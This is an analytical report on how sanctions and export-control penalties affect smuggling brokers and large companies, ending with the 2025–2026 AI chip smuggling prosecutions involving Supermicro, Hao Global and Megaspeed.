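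They then used network analysis to rank targets by how much their removal might have disrupted the network. For example, a shipping agent who serves ten smuggling firms would usually be a better target than any one of those firms. Finally, they compared their rankings with the parties that authorities had sanctioned.

Fewer than a third of the best targets in procurement and transport were under sanctions, compared with close to two-fifths of the best targets among businesses that earned money for North Korea. Mallory and colleagues estimate that authorities may have needed to sanction nearly 100 more parties to have the effect they wanted.

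*How Countries Continue to Underestimate Their Risk Exposure to North Korea*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, gives a much lower figure: the UN has sanctioned under 5% of the people, companies and ships named in UN experts' reports. That figure counts everyone named, including minor participants, so it is less useful for judging whether governments sanction the right targets.

The RAND findings weaken one common argument for displacement. Governments left most of North Korea's most important brokers alone, so the country's survival under sanctions can't show that removing them is useless. But the rankings predict disruption from a map of only those past dealings that the UN experts detected. They do not show whether another shipping agent would have taken over the ten firms.

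Fortune's *North Korea's Complex Sanctions-Evading Network Could Be Defeated* (2017) reports that C4ADS found a small number of interconnected Chinese firms handled most of North Korea's trade, so penalizing relatively few of them could defeat the network. That looks too hopeful given RAND's later estimate of nearly 100 further targets, although RAND's estimate covers the whole world and a longer period.

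### Listing an address instead of a company

The cheapest way to replace a sanctioned company is often to use another one registered at the same address. In Hong Kong, firms known as company secretaries register businesses for clients, file their annual returns and often lend them an address. Both honest traders and smugglers use these firms.

In 2024 BIS began putting addresses on the Entity List, at first to stop diversion to Russia. An exporter now needs a licence to send any item that BIS controls to a listed address, whichever company uses it. Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole* cites an estimate that more than 1,400 companies used the 16 addresses listed that year, or almost 90 per address. The policy also gives company secretaries a reason to turn away suspicious clients, since one bad client can get an address listed and subject all the others there to the licence requirement.

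BIS extended the policy to Iran in October 2025, when it listed three addresses linked to Emily Liu. US prosecutors accuse Liu, a Chinese citizen, of obtaining American electronics for Iran's military since 2007. The Treasury had sanctioned her and three of her companies in 2017, and at least two of them then dissolved. But her brother-in-law allegedly kept supplying the same Iranian firm through two other companies, registered in 2017 and 2024, which the Treasury did not sanction until October 2025.

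One of the newly listed addresses was Room 1605 of the Ho King Commercial Center, where related company secretaries had served Liu's network for about a decade. The latest, Jinzhong, left the building in January 2025, nine months before BIS listed the room. BIS had listed another office on the same floor in June 2024, and Tenyan, the company secretary there, moved to a new building about a month later. That listing may have warned Jinzhong, though Jinzhong could equally have moved for ordinary business reasons.

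Jinzhong did show some caution by ceasing to act for two clients about a month after the Treasury sanctioned each of them. This suggests that a company secretary may drop a client once it is sanctioned, but sanctioning one client does little to stop the next from arriving under a new name.

The Wisconsin Project wants BIS to list the new addresses as well. BIS would still have to respond each time companies moved, but each listing would affect dozens of companies instead of one. A move can also help investigators, because clients who follow a company secretary to a new office have to change their own registered addresses. But honest companies at a listed address need licences too, and some will lose American suppliers.

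### What decides the outcome

US sanctions removed the companies of Hamed Dehghan, a Tehran trader who supplies Iran's drone and missile programmes, but left him in business. Hindustan Times' *China is still supplying drone factories in Iran, Russia despite U.S. sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States sanctioned a web of his Hong Kong companies in 2024, and that an entirely new set had replaced them a year later. Like the Liu case, this looks at first like displacement, but Dehghan was still the buyer's agent.

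The trade in the German-designed Limbach engines that power Iran's Shahed drones may be a better example of replacement. In late 2024 the United States sanctioned Xiamen Limbach for supplying the engines to Russia. In early 2026 another company in the same Chinese city, Xiamen Victory Technology, began advertising them and offered them to Iran in an email that reached Iran Watch by accident. The company says it has not exported any to Iran or Russia, so the case shows only how easily a new seller can enter the market.

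The next table compares the cases on three features that could explain the different outcomes.

| Case | Outcome | Money or person within reach | Scarce skill | Government protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Lee | Continued at higher cost, then associates took over | Dollar funds only | Some, in making graphite | Strong until about 2019 |
| Sihai Cheng | Stopped, replacement unknown | Yes, once he travelled | Contacts inside a manufacturer | Only while he stayed in China |
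| Khan network | Stopped, with no known successor of the same kind | Several members in Europe | High | Strong for Khan himself, weak for most others |
| Emily Liu | Continued through new companies | Little | Little | Chinese inaction |
| Hamed Dehghan | Continued through new companies | Little | Little | Iran is the customer |

Whether a broker stops seems to depend mainly on whether the authorities can reach them. A protecting government matters because it keeps a broker out of reach, but China could not protect Cheng in London. Whether the trade stops depends more on how hard the broker is to replace. These are only five cases, all well known because investigators pursued them for years, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs among ordinary brokers.

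Having more to lose deters companies more clearly than it deters individual traders. Caves and Lincy (2025), in *Maximum Pressure on Iranian Arms Production*, observe that small trading firms in places such as China, Turkey and Malaysia often dissolve after sanctions and return under new names, while larger, established firms are reluctant to risk sanctions. They suggest stricter licensing for new companies, one-person businesses and companies at shared addresses, which would push trade towards firms with more to lose.

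Governments can also threaten the banks that many brokers need. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from the dollar system if they handled payments for certain goods going to Russia. In the first quarter of 2024, Turkish exports of high-priority goods to Russia reportedly fell by 40%, and shipments through Hong Kong fell by 28% over a similar period. Caves and Lincy acknowledge that part of the effect wears off as traders find other ways to pay. Many small Chinese exporters now rarely use dollars, so they have little to fear from such a threat.

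The overall trade with Iran has survived. The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year* cites Iranian customs data showing about 1,300 air shipments from China to Iran's Defence Ministry in the first half of 2026, carrying parts that could be used in drones and missiles. American officials told reporters that they could not fully stop the trade and wanted to make it more expensive. A former Treasury official argued that Russia's reliance on lower-quality Chinese parts was already making some of its drones fall out of the sky. If so, the penalties have left buyers with worse parts, which a count of shipments would not show.

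Reselling an AI server takes much less skill than building a centrifuge plant, so arresting a chip broker, like those US prosecutors have charged since 2025, is more likely to lead others to take over the trade than to end it. The exception would be a broker with something a newcomer could not quickly acquire, such as a friend in a server maker's sales department.

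## Whether fines and trade bans change large companies

Large companies can't dissolve and return under a new name as small brokers do, so penalties should work best on them. Since the 1980s, trade bans or the threat of them have forced some large companies to change within weeks. Fines have usually come years after the sales they punished and cost a small part of a year's revenue, so their effect is much harder to judge.

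### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, which the electronics group Toshiba controlled, sold a Soviet shipyard four large computer-controlled milling machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, supplied the control systems. The machines could shape propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter, so Western governments had agreed not to sell such machines to the Soviet Union. The exporters described the machines on licence forms as a simpler model.

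A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal exposed it in late 1985. Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. By the time police arrested two executives in 1987, it was too late to prosecute the original sales, so prosecutors charged them over later shipments of parts and software. In 1988 a Tokyo court gave both men suspended sentences and fined the company 2 million yen (about $16,000), roughly a thousandth of the value of the machines.

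The threat of a trade ban had far more effect. On 30 June 1987 the US Senate voted to bar imports from the whole Toshiba group, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned the next day. Later that year Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports of this kind from three years to five, and the longest export ban it could impose on a company from one year to three. Norway tightened its export law too.

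Toshiba's many American customers made the group vulnerable to a general ban, but American companies that relied on its products lobbied against one. As a result, the law Congress passed in 1988 was milder than the Senate's first vote. It barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, while the parent companies were barred only from selling to US government agencies.

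### ZTE's fine and its trade ban

The Chinese telecommunications company ZTE received a fine and then a trade ban, so its reactions to the two can be compared. In March 2017 it admitted exporting American equipment to Iran and lying to investigators, and agreed to pay $892 million, with another $300 million suspended. Prosecutors valued the American goods at about $32 million. The payment was about 28 times that amount because three agencies punished ZTE together, and the case also covered obstruction of justice and shipments to North Korea.

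ZTE had told BIS that it was disciplining the employees responsible. In early 2018 it admitted that, although it had dismissed four senior employees, it had paid 35 others their full bonuses. On 15 April BIS activated a seven-year denial order that it had suspended under the 2017 settlement. ZTE could no longer buy the American chips and software its products needed, and within four weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped.

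President Trump then said he wanted to get ZTE back into business. In June the company agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its entire board and accept, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by BIS. BIS lifted the ban in July.

The ban worked within weeks, whereas a fine of almost $900 million had not worked after a year. But the ban lasted only three months, and other companies could conclude that a government may lift a ban on a major employer if keeping it would do enough diplomatic or economic harm.

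### Seven penalties compared

The next table compares those two cases with five recent ones. The recent figures come mainly from BIS (2023), BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* and three BIS settlement orders: *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* and *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026). The delay is the time between the last known violation and the penalty.

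| Company | Violation | Illegal sales | Fine | Penalty multiple | Delay | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine (1988) | Milling machines to a Soviet shipyard | $17 million | $16,000 | 0.001 | About 4 years | Leaders of its parent company resigned |
| ZTE (2017) | American equipment to Iran | $32 million | $892 million | 28 | About 1 year | Paid bonuses to staff it had promised to punish |
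| Seagate (2023) | Hard drives to Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 | 19 months | Agreed to several years of audits |
| Cadence (2025) | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $45 million | $95 million, plus criminal penalties | 2.1 | 4 years 5 months | Agreed to two audits |
| Exyte (January 2026) | Factory equipment to SMIC | $2.9 million | $1.5 million | 0.53 | 3 years 9 months | Invested in its compliance programme |
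| Applied Materials (February 2026) | Chipmaking machines to SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 | 3 years 7 months | Agreed to two audits, responsible executives left |
| Bosch (June 2026) | Sensors and software to Huawei | $72 million | $36 million | 0.5 | 21 months | Added 66 compliance staff |

Smaller cases vary even more. In November 2024, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 for sending $17.1 million of silicon wafers to a company on the Entity List, or 0.03 times their value. Two months later, the machine tool maker Haas Automation paid $1.5 million over parts worth $29,254, or 51 times their value. Haas's fine could be that large because it had 42 violations, each subject to the fixed maximum. The same maximum probably explains why Cadence's civil fine was slightly more than twice its sales.

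An export manager would find it hard to predict a fine from these cases. Seagate, which sold openly to Huawei for more than a year, paid a smaller multiple of the sales involved than Bosch, which reported itself. A fine of twice Seagate's sales to Huawei would have been $2.2 billion, and BIS may have doubted that it could win that much or that Seagate could pay it.

### Seagate and its rivals

In August 2020 the United States extended its restrictions on Huawei to some goods made entirely abroad. Under this foreign direct product rule, a company needed a licence to sell Huawei a product if important equipment in the factory was based on certain American technology or software. Two of the world's three hard drive makers, Western Digital and Toshiba, stopped supplying Huawei. The third, Seagate, announced that it would continue, and shipped Huawei more than 7.4 million drives over the next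 13 months.

Seagate's rivals also supplied Huawei and faced the same rule, and they stopped selling to it before BIS had punished anyone under that rule. So some large companies will give up a valuable customer when the law changes, whether because they fear a penalty or because they routinely obey the law. Their withdrawal also made the violation more profitable for Seagate, which became Huawei's only supplier and signed a three-year cooperation agreement with it.

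BIS estimated that the $300 million fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales, but the company could pay it in instalments of $15 million a quarter for five years, according to TweakTown's *Seagate to pay the US Gov $300 million for selling hard drives*. At a discount rate of 15% a year, those payments were worth about $210 million on the day of the settlement. If the profit was just under $150 million, the sales would have been worth making unless Seagate thought the chance of such a fine was above 70%.

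### Cadence and the customer it dropped

Cadence's customer Central South CAD Center was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology. Since February 2015, anyone sending the university goods covered by US export rules has needed a licence. The Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* states that Cadence and its employees knew about the alias and exported design tools to the customer at least 59 times before the company ended the relationship in September 2020.

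Cadence's violations continued after it stopped doing business with the forbidden customer. It agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a chip company that shared staff with the customer, and BIS counted two more violations between November 2020 and February 2021. A supplier can truthfully report that it has dropped a forbidden customer while the same people still have its goods.

DLA Piper (2025) puts Cadence's criminal fine and forfeiture at almost $118 million, part of which counted towards the civil penalty. After those credits, Cadence owed $140.6 million in total, which was more than the civil fine alone and about 3.1 times the value of its sales. GRC Report's *Cadence to Pay Over $140 Million & Plead Guilty* says the company received only a 20% reduction because it had not cooperated fully.

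The civil settlement may also affect how other companies treat doubtful customers. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) notes that BIS relied not only on what Cadence actually knew but also on what it had "reason to know", including facts it was aware were highly probable. If BIS applies that standard consistently, companies gain less from the convenient ignorance that Grunewald and Fist described.

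### Why the Korean assembly plan failed

Between 2016 and 2020 Applied Materials sold SMIC about $1.4 billion of chipmaking machines, most of which needed no licence. In spring 2020 the company expected new restrictions, and its trade staff began to discuss finishing some ion implanters in South Korea. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. On 25 September BIS told the company it now needed a licence to sell them to SMIC. The next day a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan.

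After SMIC ordered a machine, workers in Massachusetts partly built it and shipped it to Korea with nearly all the parts needed to complete it. Workers in Korea finished the assembly, tested the machine and sent it to China. The company used this process only for SMIC and kept supplying its other customers from Massachusetts.

The legal argument depended on the machines' country of origin. US export rules cover an American-made item anywhere in the world. They usually cover a foreign-made item only if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of it, or if the foreign direct product rule applies. Applied Materials' trade staff believed that the work in Korea made the implanters foreign, so only those two tests would apply. They borrowed this idea from customs law, where a "substantial transformation" can change a product's country of origin for tariffs. Their checklist gave great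 weight to the hours of labour performed in Korea.

BIS replied that the phrase does not appear in the export rules and that hours of labour are irrelevant. Production had begun in the United States, and workers in Korea had added almost nothing from outside the country where it began. Some modules were only stored in Korea. The implanters had therefore remained American, and the company should never have applied the 25% test.

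Even after the decision, a machine that a company really makes abroad, with enough foreign content, can still fall outside the rules, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. BIS has since removed the 25% allowance for some chipmaking equipment going to SMIC and certain other listed companies. Without such changes, a heavy fine for moving only part of production abroad could encourage the next company to move all of it.

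### Misreading a rule and evading it

A fine deters a company only if the company believes it may be breaking the law. A company that is sure its sales are legal expects no penalty, so doubling the fine does not change its decision. Larger fines can still help indirectly by making managers pay for better legal advice before they rely on a convenient interpretation of the law. Clearer guidance may correct such misreadings less expensively, but it does not stop someone who already understands the rule and forges the paperwork, as the exporters did in the Toshiba case.

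In an interview with the risk-research company Kharon, the trade lawyer Fisher-Owens distinguished companies that did not know the law from those that misunderstood how far it extends. Coastal PVA Technology, a small Californian supplier that sold to SMIC, had no written compliance procedures and said it did not know the sales were illegal. Exyte's Shanghai branch knew that SMIC was the customer but did not realise that American rules applied when a Chinese distributor delivered goods within China.

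Applied Materials is harder to classify as a deliberate or mistaken violator. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to its misunderstanding of the regulations, and BIS also described the company's belief as mistaken in its order. The company was applying for licences to ship the same kind of machines directly from Massachusetts, which a deliberate smuggler would be unlikely to do. But those applications show that it knew the government wanted to approve such sales first. It designed the Korean process to make approval unnecessary, and its compliance system blocked shipments to SMIC until staff manually overrode the block.

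The error also suited Applied Materials' financial interests. The implanters brought in $112 million to $150 million a year, but the company feared that losing SMIC altogether would cost it more than $1 billion a year. If that whole sum was revenue and a quarter of it was profit, keeping SMIC for one year was worth about as much as the $252 million fine. Some of the other sales to SMIC were legal, so regulators could not count them in the fine.

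Fines based on the value of the illegal sales can be too low to deter a supplier, even at the maximum multiple, if filling a small forbidden order helps it keep a much larger lawful customer. A server maker that fears losing its biggest buyer could be tempted to fill such an order.

Applied Materials' settlement with BIS also includes a three-year denial order, an export ban that BIS has suspended. The company earned about 90% of its revenue abroad when it made the shipments, so the ban would hurt it far more than the fine. But Applied Materials is one of America's most important technology companies, and the ban would also harm the chipmakers that use its machines. Although BIS imposed such a ban on a Chinese company for three months in 2018, managers at Applied Materials may reasonably doubt that it would do the same to them.

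### What a company gains by confessing

BIS's penalty guidelines give companies a reason to report themselves, because voluntary self-disclosure halves the starting point for a fine. Without disclosure, the starting point can be as high as the value of the sale for a less serious violation, or the legal maximum for a serious one. BIS can then adjust the fine for cooperation and other circumstances.

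Exyte reported its own violations and paid a penalty of about half the value of the sales involved, close to the guideline for a less serious case. The penalty was roughly a quarter of the legal maximum of about $5.7 million.

Bosch, the German engineering group, also paid half the value of its sales after reporting itself, but its record was much worse. It had more than 400,000 employees, but only two, both in the United States and one of them part time, mainly advised its businesses on US export controls. In August 2020 a compliance employee in Germany confused the foreign direct product rule with the 25% test and wrongly told Bosch's sensor business that it could keep supplying Huawei. Over the next four years, several other companies told Bosch in letters, emails and certificates that products made with their equipment or in their factories could not go to Huawei without a licence.

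In June 2023, a potential supplier refused to let Bosch sell the supplier's products to Huawei, citing the $300 million fine against Seagate two months earlier. A Bosch compliance employee wrongly dismissed this as the supplier's "internal policy", and the head of the sensor business concluded that the supplier was unsuitable. Bosch was breaking the same rule as Seagate, but it ignored the warning and continued its shipments until September 2024.

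The Justice Department also decided not to prosecute Bosch. In March 2026, the department announced a corporate enforcement policy (Holland & Knight, 2026) under which a company can avoid prosecution if it reports a violation promptly, cooperates fully and corrects the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. According to the department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, Bosch was the first company that its national security lawyers declined to prosecute under the policy.

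In its letter to Bosch, the Justice Department (2026) made this conditional on the company giving up its $11.4 million profit. But the department and BIS credited the payments against each other, so giving up the profit did not increase the $36.2 million that Bosch paid in total.

The policy can greatly change a company's decision about whether to confess. Confessing cost Bosch $36.2 million. If BIS would otherwise have discovered the sales and fined Bosch their full value of $72.4 million, confessing was cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery was above 50%. If discovery would also have led to a conviction, a civil fine of twice the value of the sales and forfeiture of the proceeds would have cost Bosch $217 million in total. Confessing would then have been cheaper on average if the chance of discovery was above 17%.

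Companies with the most to hide may gain the least from the policy. A company that planned its violation carefully may worry that disclosing it would give prosecutors evidence without guaranteeing leniency, because they could find aggravating circumstances. Bosch maintained that its mistakes were not wilful, and the department closed the case without investigating further.

The policy can also create a conflict of interest between a company and its managers. The letter to Bosch does not protect any individual from prosecution. A board that learns of a diversion has a strong reason to report it quickly, but the manager who arranged it has an equally strong reason to hide it from the board. Companies will therefore use the policy more often if other employees can see the warning signs and have someone to report them to.

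### Larger totals and less training

The 18-fold rise in penalties that Kessler described to Congress covers both civil and criminal cases. BIS reports that civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, while criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million. Based on these rounded figures, the total rose about 20-fold.

Cadence's settlement accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025. Without it, the total would have been about $13 million, only slightly more than in 2024. Indictments rose less steeply, from 112 to 162. Penalties have continued to rise in 2026, when Applied Materials' fine alone was more than twice the 2025 civil total.

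BIS's figures only partly support the warning from CSIS about slower training and outreach. The agency answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before. That could mean it was helping more companies, or that more companies were confused. Its average processing time for licence applications rose from 60 days in 2024 to 62 in 2025.

Training would probably have helped Coastal, which had no procedures, and Exyte, which had overlooked one part of the rules. It is less clear that training would have helped Bosch, whose suppliers had explained the rule correctly and at no charge. The problem was that nobody with enough expertise and authority followed up the suppliers' warnings.

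Companies also depend on information from their customers. Fisher-Owens told Kharon that exporters could until recently require Chinese distributors to name their end users. Beijing has since instructed Chinese businesses to ignore some US sanctions, which makes disclosure riskier for the distributors. A company that a penalty has made more careful may therefore find it harder to check its sales than it would have a few years ago.

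### Signs that a company has changed

A company's promise to improve is weak evidence that it will. ZTE paid bonuses to employees it claimed to be punishing, and BIS discovered the false statements only after it asked for documents. BIS (2026) announced that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for Applied Materials' shipments no longer worked at the company, but did not say whether the company had dismissed them or they had left with generous payments. How they left would affect how seriously their successors take the rules.

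Audits are more useful if someone outside the company examines them. Applied Materials must audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to China for 2026 and 2027 and send BIS the results of each audit in the middle of the following year. The audits are internal, and the order does not require the company to publish them. BIS can activate the suspended trade ban if the company fails to pay the fine or complete the audits on time, but the order does not tie the ban to what the audits find.

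Hiring compliance staff is harder to fake. If each of Bosch's 66 additional compliance employees costs $150,000 a year, together they cost almost $10 million a year, nearly as much as the company earned from four years of illegal sales. They deal with all of Bosch's trade, so this comparison doesn't show that the spending is wasteful, but it helps explain why a company would not hire them until it had to. Bosch's case is the best recent evidence that a large company spent serious money to prevent another violation. However, the fine was only about 0.04% of its annual revenue, so the company may have acted mostly because it was caught and threatened with prosecution.

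The best evidence that penalties change companies would be an absence of repeat offences, but that takes years to establish. Cadence, Exyte and Applied Materials had all stopped their known violations before BIS fined Seagate in April 2023, so their cases can't show whether the larger fines since then have deterred anyone. If any of them broke the rules again in 2026, and the case took about as long to become public as the earlier ones, the public wouldn't learn of it until about 2030.

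One company broke export rules again after a substantial penalty. The camera maker FLIR agreed in 2018 to pay the State Department $30 million over violations of arms export rules. Teledyne later bought it, and in February 2026 Teledyne FLIR and its affiliates paid BIS $1 million. Mondaq reports that one affiliate had sent thermal cameras to an address on the Entity List eight times in 2024. The second offence differed from the first, since the owner and the rules had changed, but the earlier penalty had not led to reliable checks throughout the business.

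Settlements provide little evidence about companies that were never caught. Exyte and Bosch reported themselves, and Seagate had publicly announced that it would keep selling to Huawei. These cases would not include a company that hid its sales well, or one that refused an order because Seagate had been fined. BIS could learn more by auditing a random sample of exporters every year and checking whether violations became less common after a large fine.

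## What the AI chip cases show about each kind of supplier

The fines and trade bans on large companies involved machine tools, hard drives, software and chipmaking equipment. In the AI chip cases, US prosecutors have so far pursued individuals and small firms. By November 2026 they had charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). Prosecutors had not charged Nvidia or Supermicro, the server maker whose co-founder is one of the defendants.

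The next table shows where the main cases stood at the start of December 2026. It draws on the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* and its *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) and Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

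| Case | Value of the goods | Who faces charges | Position | Longest possible prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About $2.5 billion of servers, of which at least $510 million allegedly reached China in a few weeks | A co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor | The contractor pleaded guilty, the co-founder denies the charges, the manager is a fugitive | 20 years for the main charge |
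| Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips | The company and its owner | Both pleaded guilty | 10 years for each smuggling offence |
| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million of servers | The owner | Awaiting trial | 20 years for the main charge |
| Megaspeed | About $2 billion of Nvidia chips, an unknown share of which went to China | Nobody | Under criminal investigation, on the Entity List since 23 November 2026 | None so far |

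### The co-founder of a server maker

Prosecutors allege that Wally Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board, worked with Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, to sell servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. That company ordered the servers as if for its own use, and Willy Sun, a contractor, allegedly helped with the orders and with concealing the scheme.

Supermicro profited from the sales whether or not its other managers knew where the servers were going. The pass-through company accounted for 5% of what Supermicro earned in 2024 and 2025, according to *Inside Job* (The Wire China, 2026). *Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal* (Duprey, 2026) puts Supermicro's gross margin in spring 2025 at 9.5%, close to the 10% assumed for a server maker in the break-even calculations. At a 9.5% margin, $2.5 billion of sales would have earned Supermicro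 about $240 million before overheads.

Liaw's own gain is less obvious. His Supermicro shares, roughly 2.5% of the company, were worth about $464 million, according to FactSet data cited by Circlo. His share of the $240 million would be about $6 million, although fast-growing sales could have added much more to the value of his stake. He risked prison at the age of 71 and a collapse in the share price. If the charges are true, he either thought he was very unlikely to be caught or cared about the company's growth for its own sake.

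Advance notice of new export restrictions seems to have led one supplier to bring sales forward. In January 2025 Washington announced restrictions that would start on 13 May. "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Liaw allegedly wrote to an executive at the pass-through company, in a message quoted in the indictment. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and the middle of May, about a fifth of the two-year total in roughly three weeks. Selling those servers to China was already illegal, so the new rule mattered mainly because it threatened the route through South-East Asia.

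News of arrests had less effect. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, reports that the executive sent Liaw an article about accused chip smugglers in March 2025 and said he was very concerned. Liaw allegedly reassured him and went back to asking about orders. When a broker sent him news of more arrests in August, Liaw replied with sobbing-face emojis and, according to prosecutors, carried on. As the orders grew, the defendants allegedly put more effort into concealment and used dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

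The broker in the earlier example reacted the same way when a heavier fine made it worthwhile to pay for concealment. But we can't tell from this case how common the reaction is, because another sales manager may have read the same articles and turned down an order without prosecutors ever hearing about it.

### A guilty plea and a delayed trial

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, The Indian Express reports. The terms of his plea agreement with prosecutors are not public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. If he has agreed to testify, the threat of prison will have helped turn him into a witness, much as fear of the consequences helped turn the Tinners into informants in the Khan investigation. His plea does not establish that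 Liaw is guilty.

In June 2026, the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, as Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Liaw's lawyer had disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed documents from Supermicro, and argued that some of them could help the defence.

The US attorney in Manhattan said when announcing the charges that the law is meaningless without swift action (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Sun will be sentenced in September 2027, almost four years after the alleged scheme began around October 2023.

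### Supermicro's defence and its record

Supermicro says it was the victim, and stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant. It ended its contract with Sun and put Liaw and Chang on leave, and Liaw gave up his board seat. In August 2026 the company announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company also dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules.

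The best evidence for Supermicro's account is the alleged use of warehouses full of replicas to deceive it, which would have been unnecessary if Supermicro already knew the truth. Its compliance staff began checking the pass-through company in late 2024 and arranged a more rigorous audit for August 2025.

However, the man accused of running the scheme was a director, and the customer was hard to overlook because it was already Supermicro's 11th-largest by the middle of 2024. That year, an earlier internal investigation reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had diverted products, while the alleged smuggling was under way.

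Supermicro had also broken export law before. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to exporting 300 motherboards to Dubai that it knew were going to Iran. *Supermicro Pays the Price for Illegal Exports to Iran* (Burns, 2006) values them at just under $30,000, while The Register (2006) puts the price at $50,000. The criminal fine was $150,000, so the penalty multiple was between three and five, higher than in most of the recent settlements. Including two civil penalties for other sales to Iran, the company paid about $455,000 in total.

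The sales director who had handled the Iranian business also agreed to pay a $60,000 fine, as ExportLawBlog's *BIS Fines Supermicro Employee $60,000 for Exports to Iran* (2007) reports. Supermicro set up an export control programme before the formal charges, and according to the sentencing memo, the fines were sufficient to deter other companies from similar crimes.

The 2006 penalties did not clearly fail. Neither Liaw nor the current chief executive was charged over Iran, and nearly two decades passed without another publicly known case against the company. But Supermicro's sales have since grown to tens of billions of dollars a year, so a $455,000 bill would be trivial to it today. The penalties also left behind a compliance programme, which the alleged conspirators then had to get around.

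### Owners who can go to prison

At a small firm, the person who arranges a diversion usually owns the company and keeps the profit. The firm has no board to deceive and few shareholders to absorb the loss.

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Their case was part of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that the Justice Department announced in December 2025. Agents also arrested the head of an IT company in Virginia and the owner of a technology company in New York. Prosecutors accuse the wider network of using stand-in buyers in the United States and disguising the chips as ordinary computer parts.

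Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California's San Gabriel Valley, was arrested on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he used false paperwork and shipped servers through third countries, and an FBI official said he had sold them to the Chinese government. He has not yet stood trial.

Few small traders could pay even a tenth of the $320 million fine that the law allows for sales of $160 million, but prison can deter them whatever they can pay. Suppose an owner keeps 5% of the $160 million, or $8 million, and expects a 25% chance of serving ten years. That is 2.5 expected years in prison, so the owner would get $3.2 million for each one. Many people would refuse that, but far more would accept if they put the chance of prison at 5%, because they would then get $16 million for each expected year.

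The rules can change while a case is in progress. On the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Hsu's earlier sales were still crimes. But if traders see the government permit sales of a product that people have gone to prison for selling, they may expect the next ban to be temporary. Legal sales also make smuggling less profitable, however, which reduces the incentive to divert chips.

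The stand-in buyers create extra work for honest suppliers. Arnold & Porter advises companies to identify the end user of AI chips even when the buyer is American. A distributor that used to check only its export orders now has reason to check domestic ones too.

### Megaspeed and the missing listing

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that grew out of an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud-computing firm with state investors. Megaspeed allegedly made its Nvidia chips available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. The difference matters legally because renting computing power to Chinese customers was generally lawful until the new rule of November 2026. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

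The two departments published their timeline on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments announced no charges and did not mention the Entity List.

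BIS added Megaspeed to the list on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had all supported a listing "for months", but that Commerce "has the pen" (Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the Commerce Secretary that his department had delayed despite repeated warnings (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*).

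Commerce has not explained the delay, but one possible reason is that it had stopped listing companies. According to Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis*, BIS added none between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision, and held off listing more than 100 others while the administration tried to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. That pause would explain most of the 17-month delay, but not the summer of 2025, when BIS was still adding companies.

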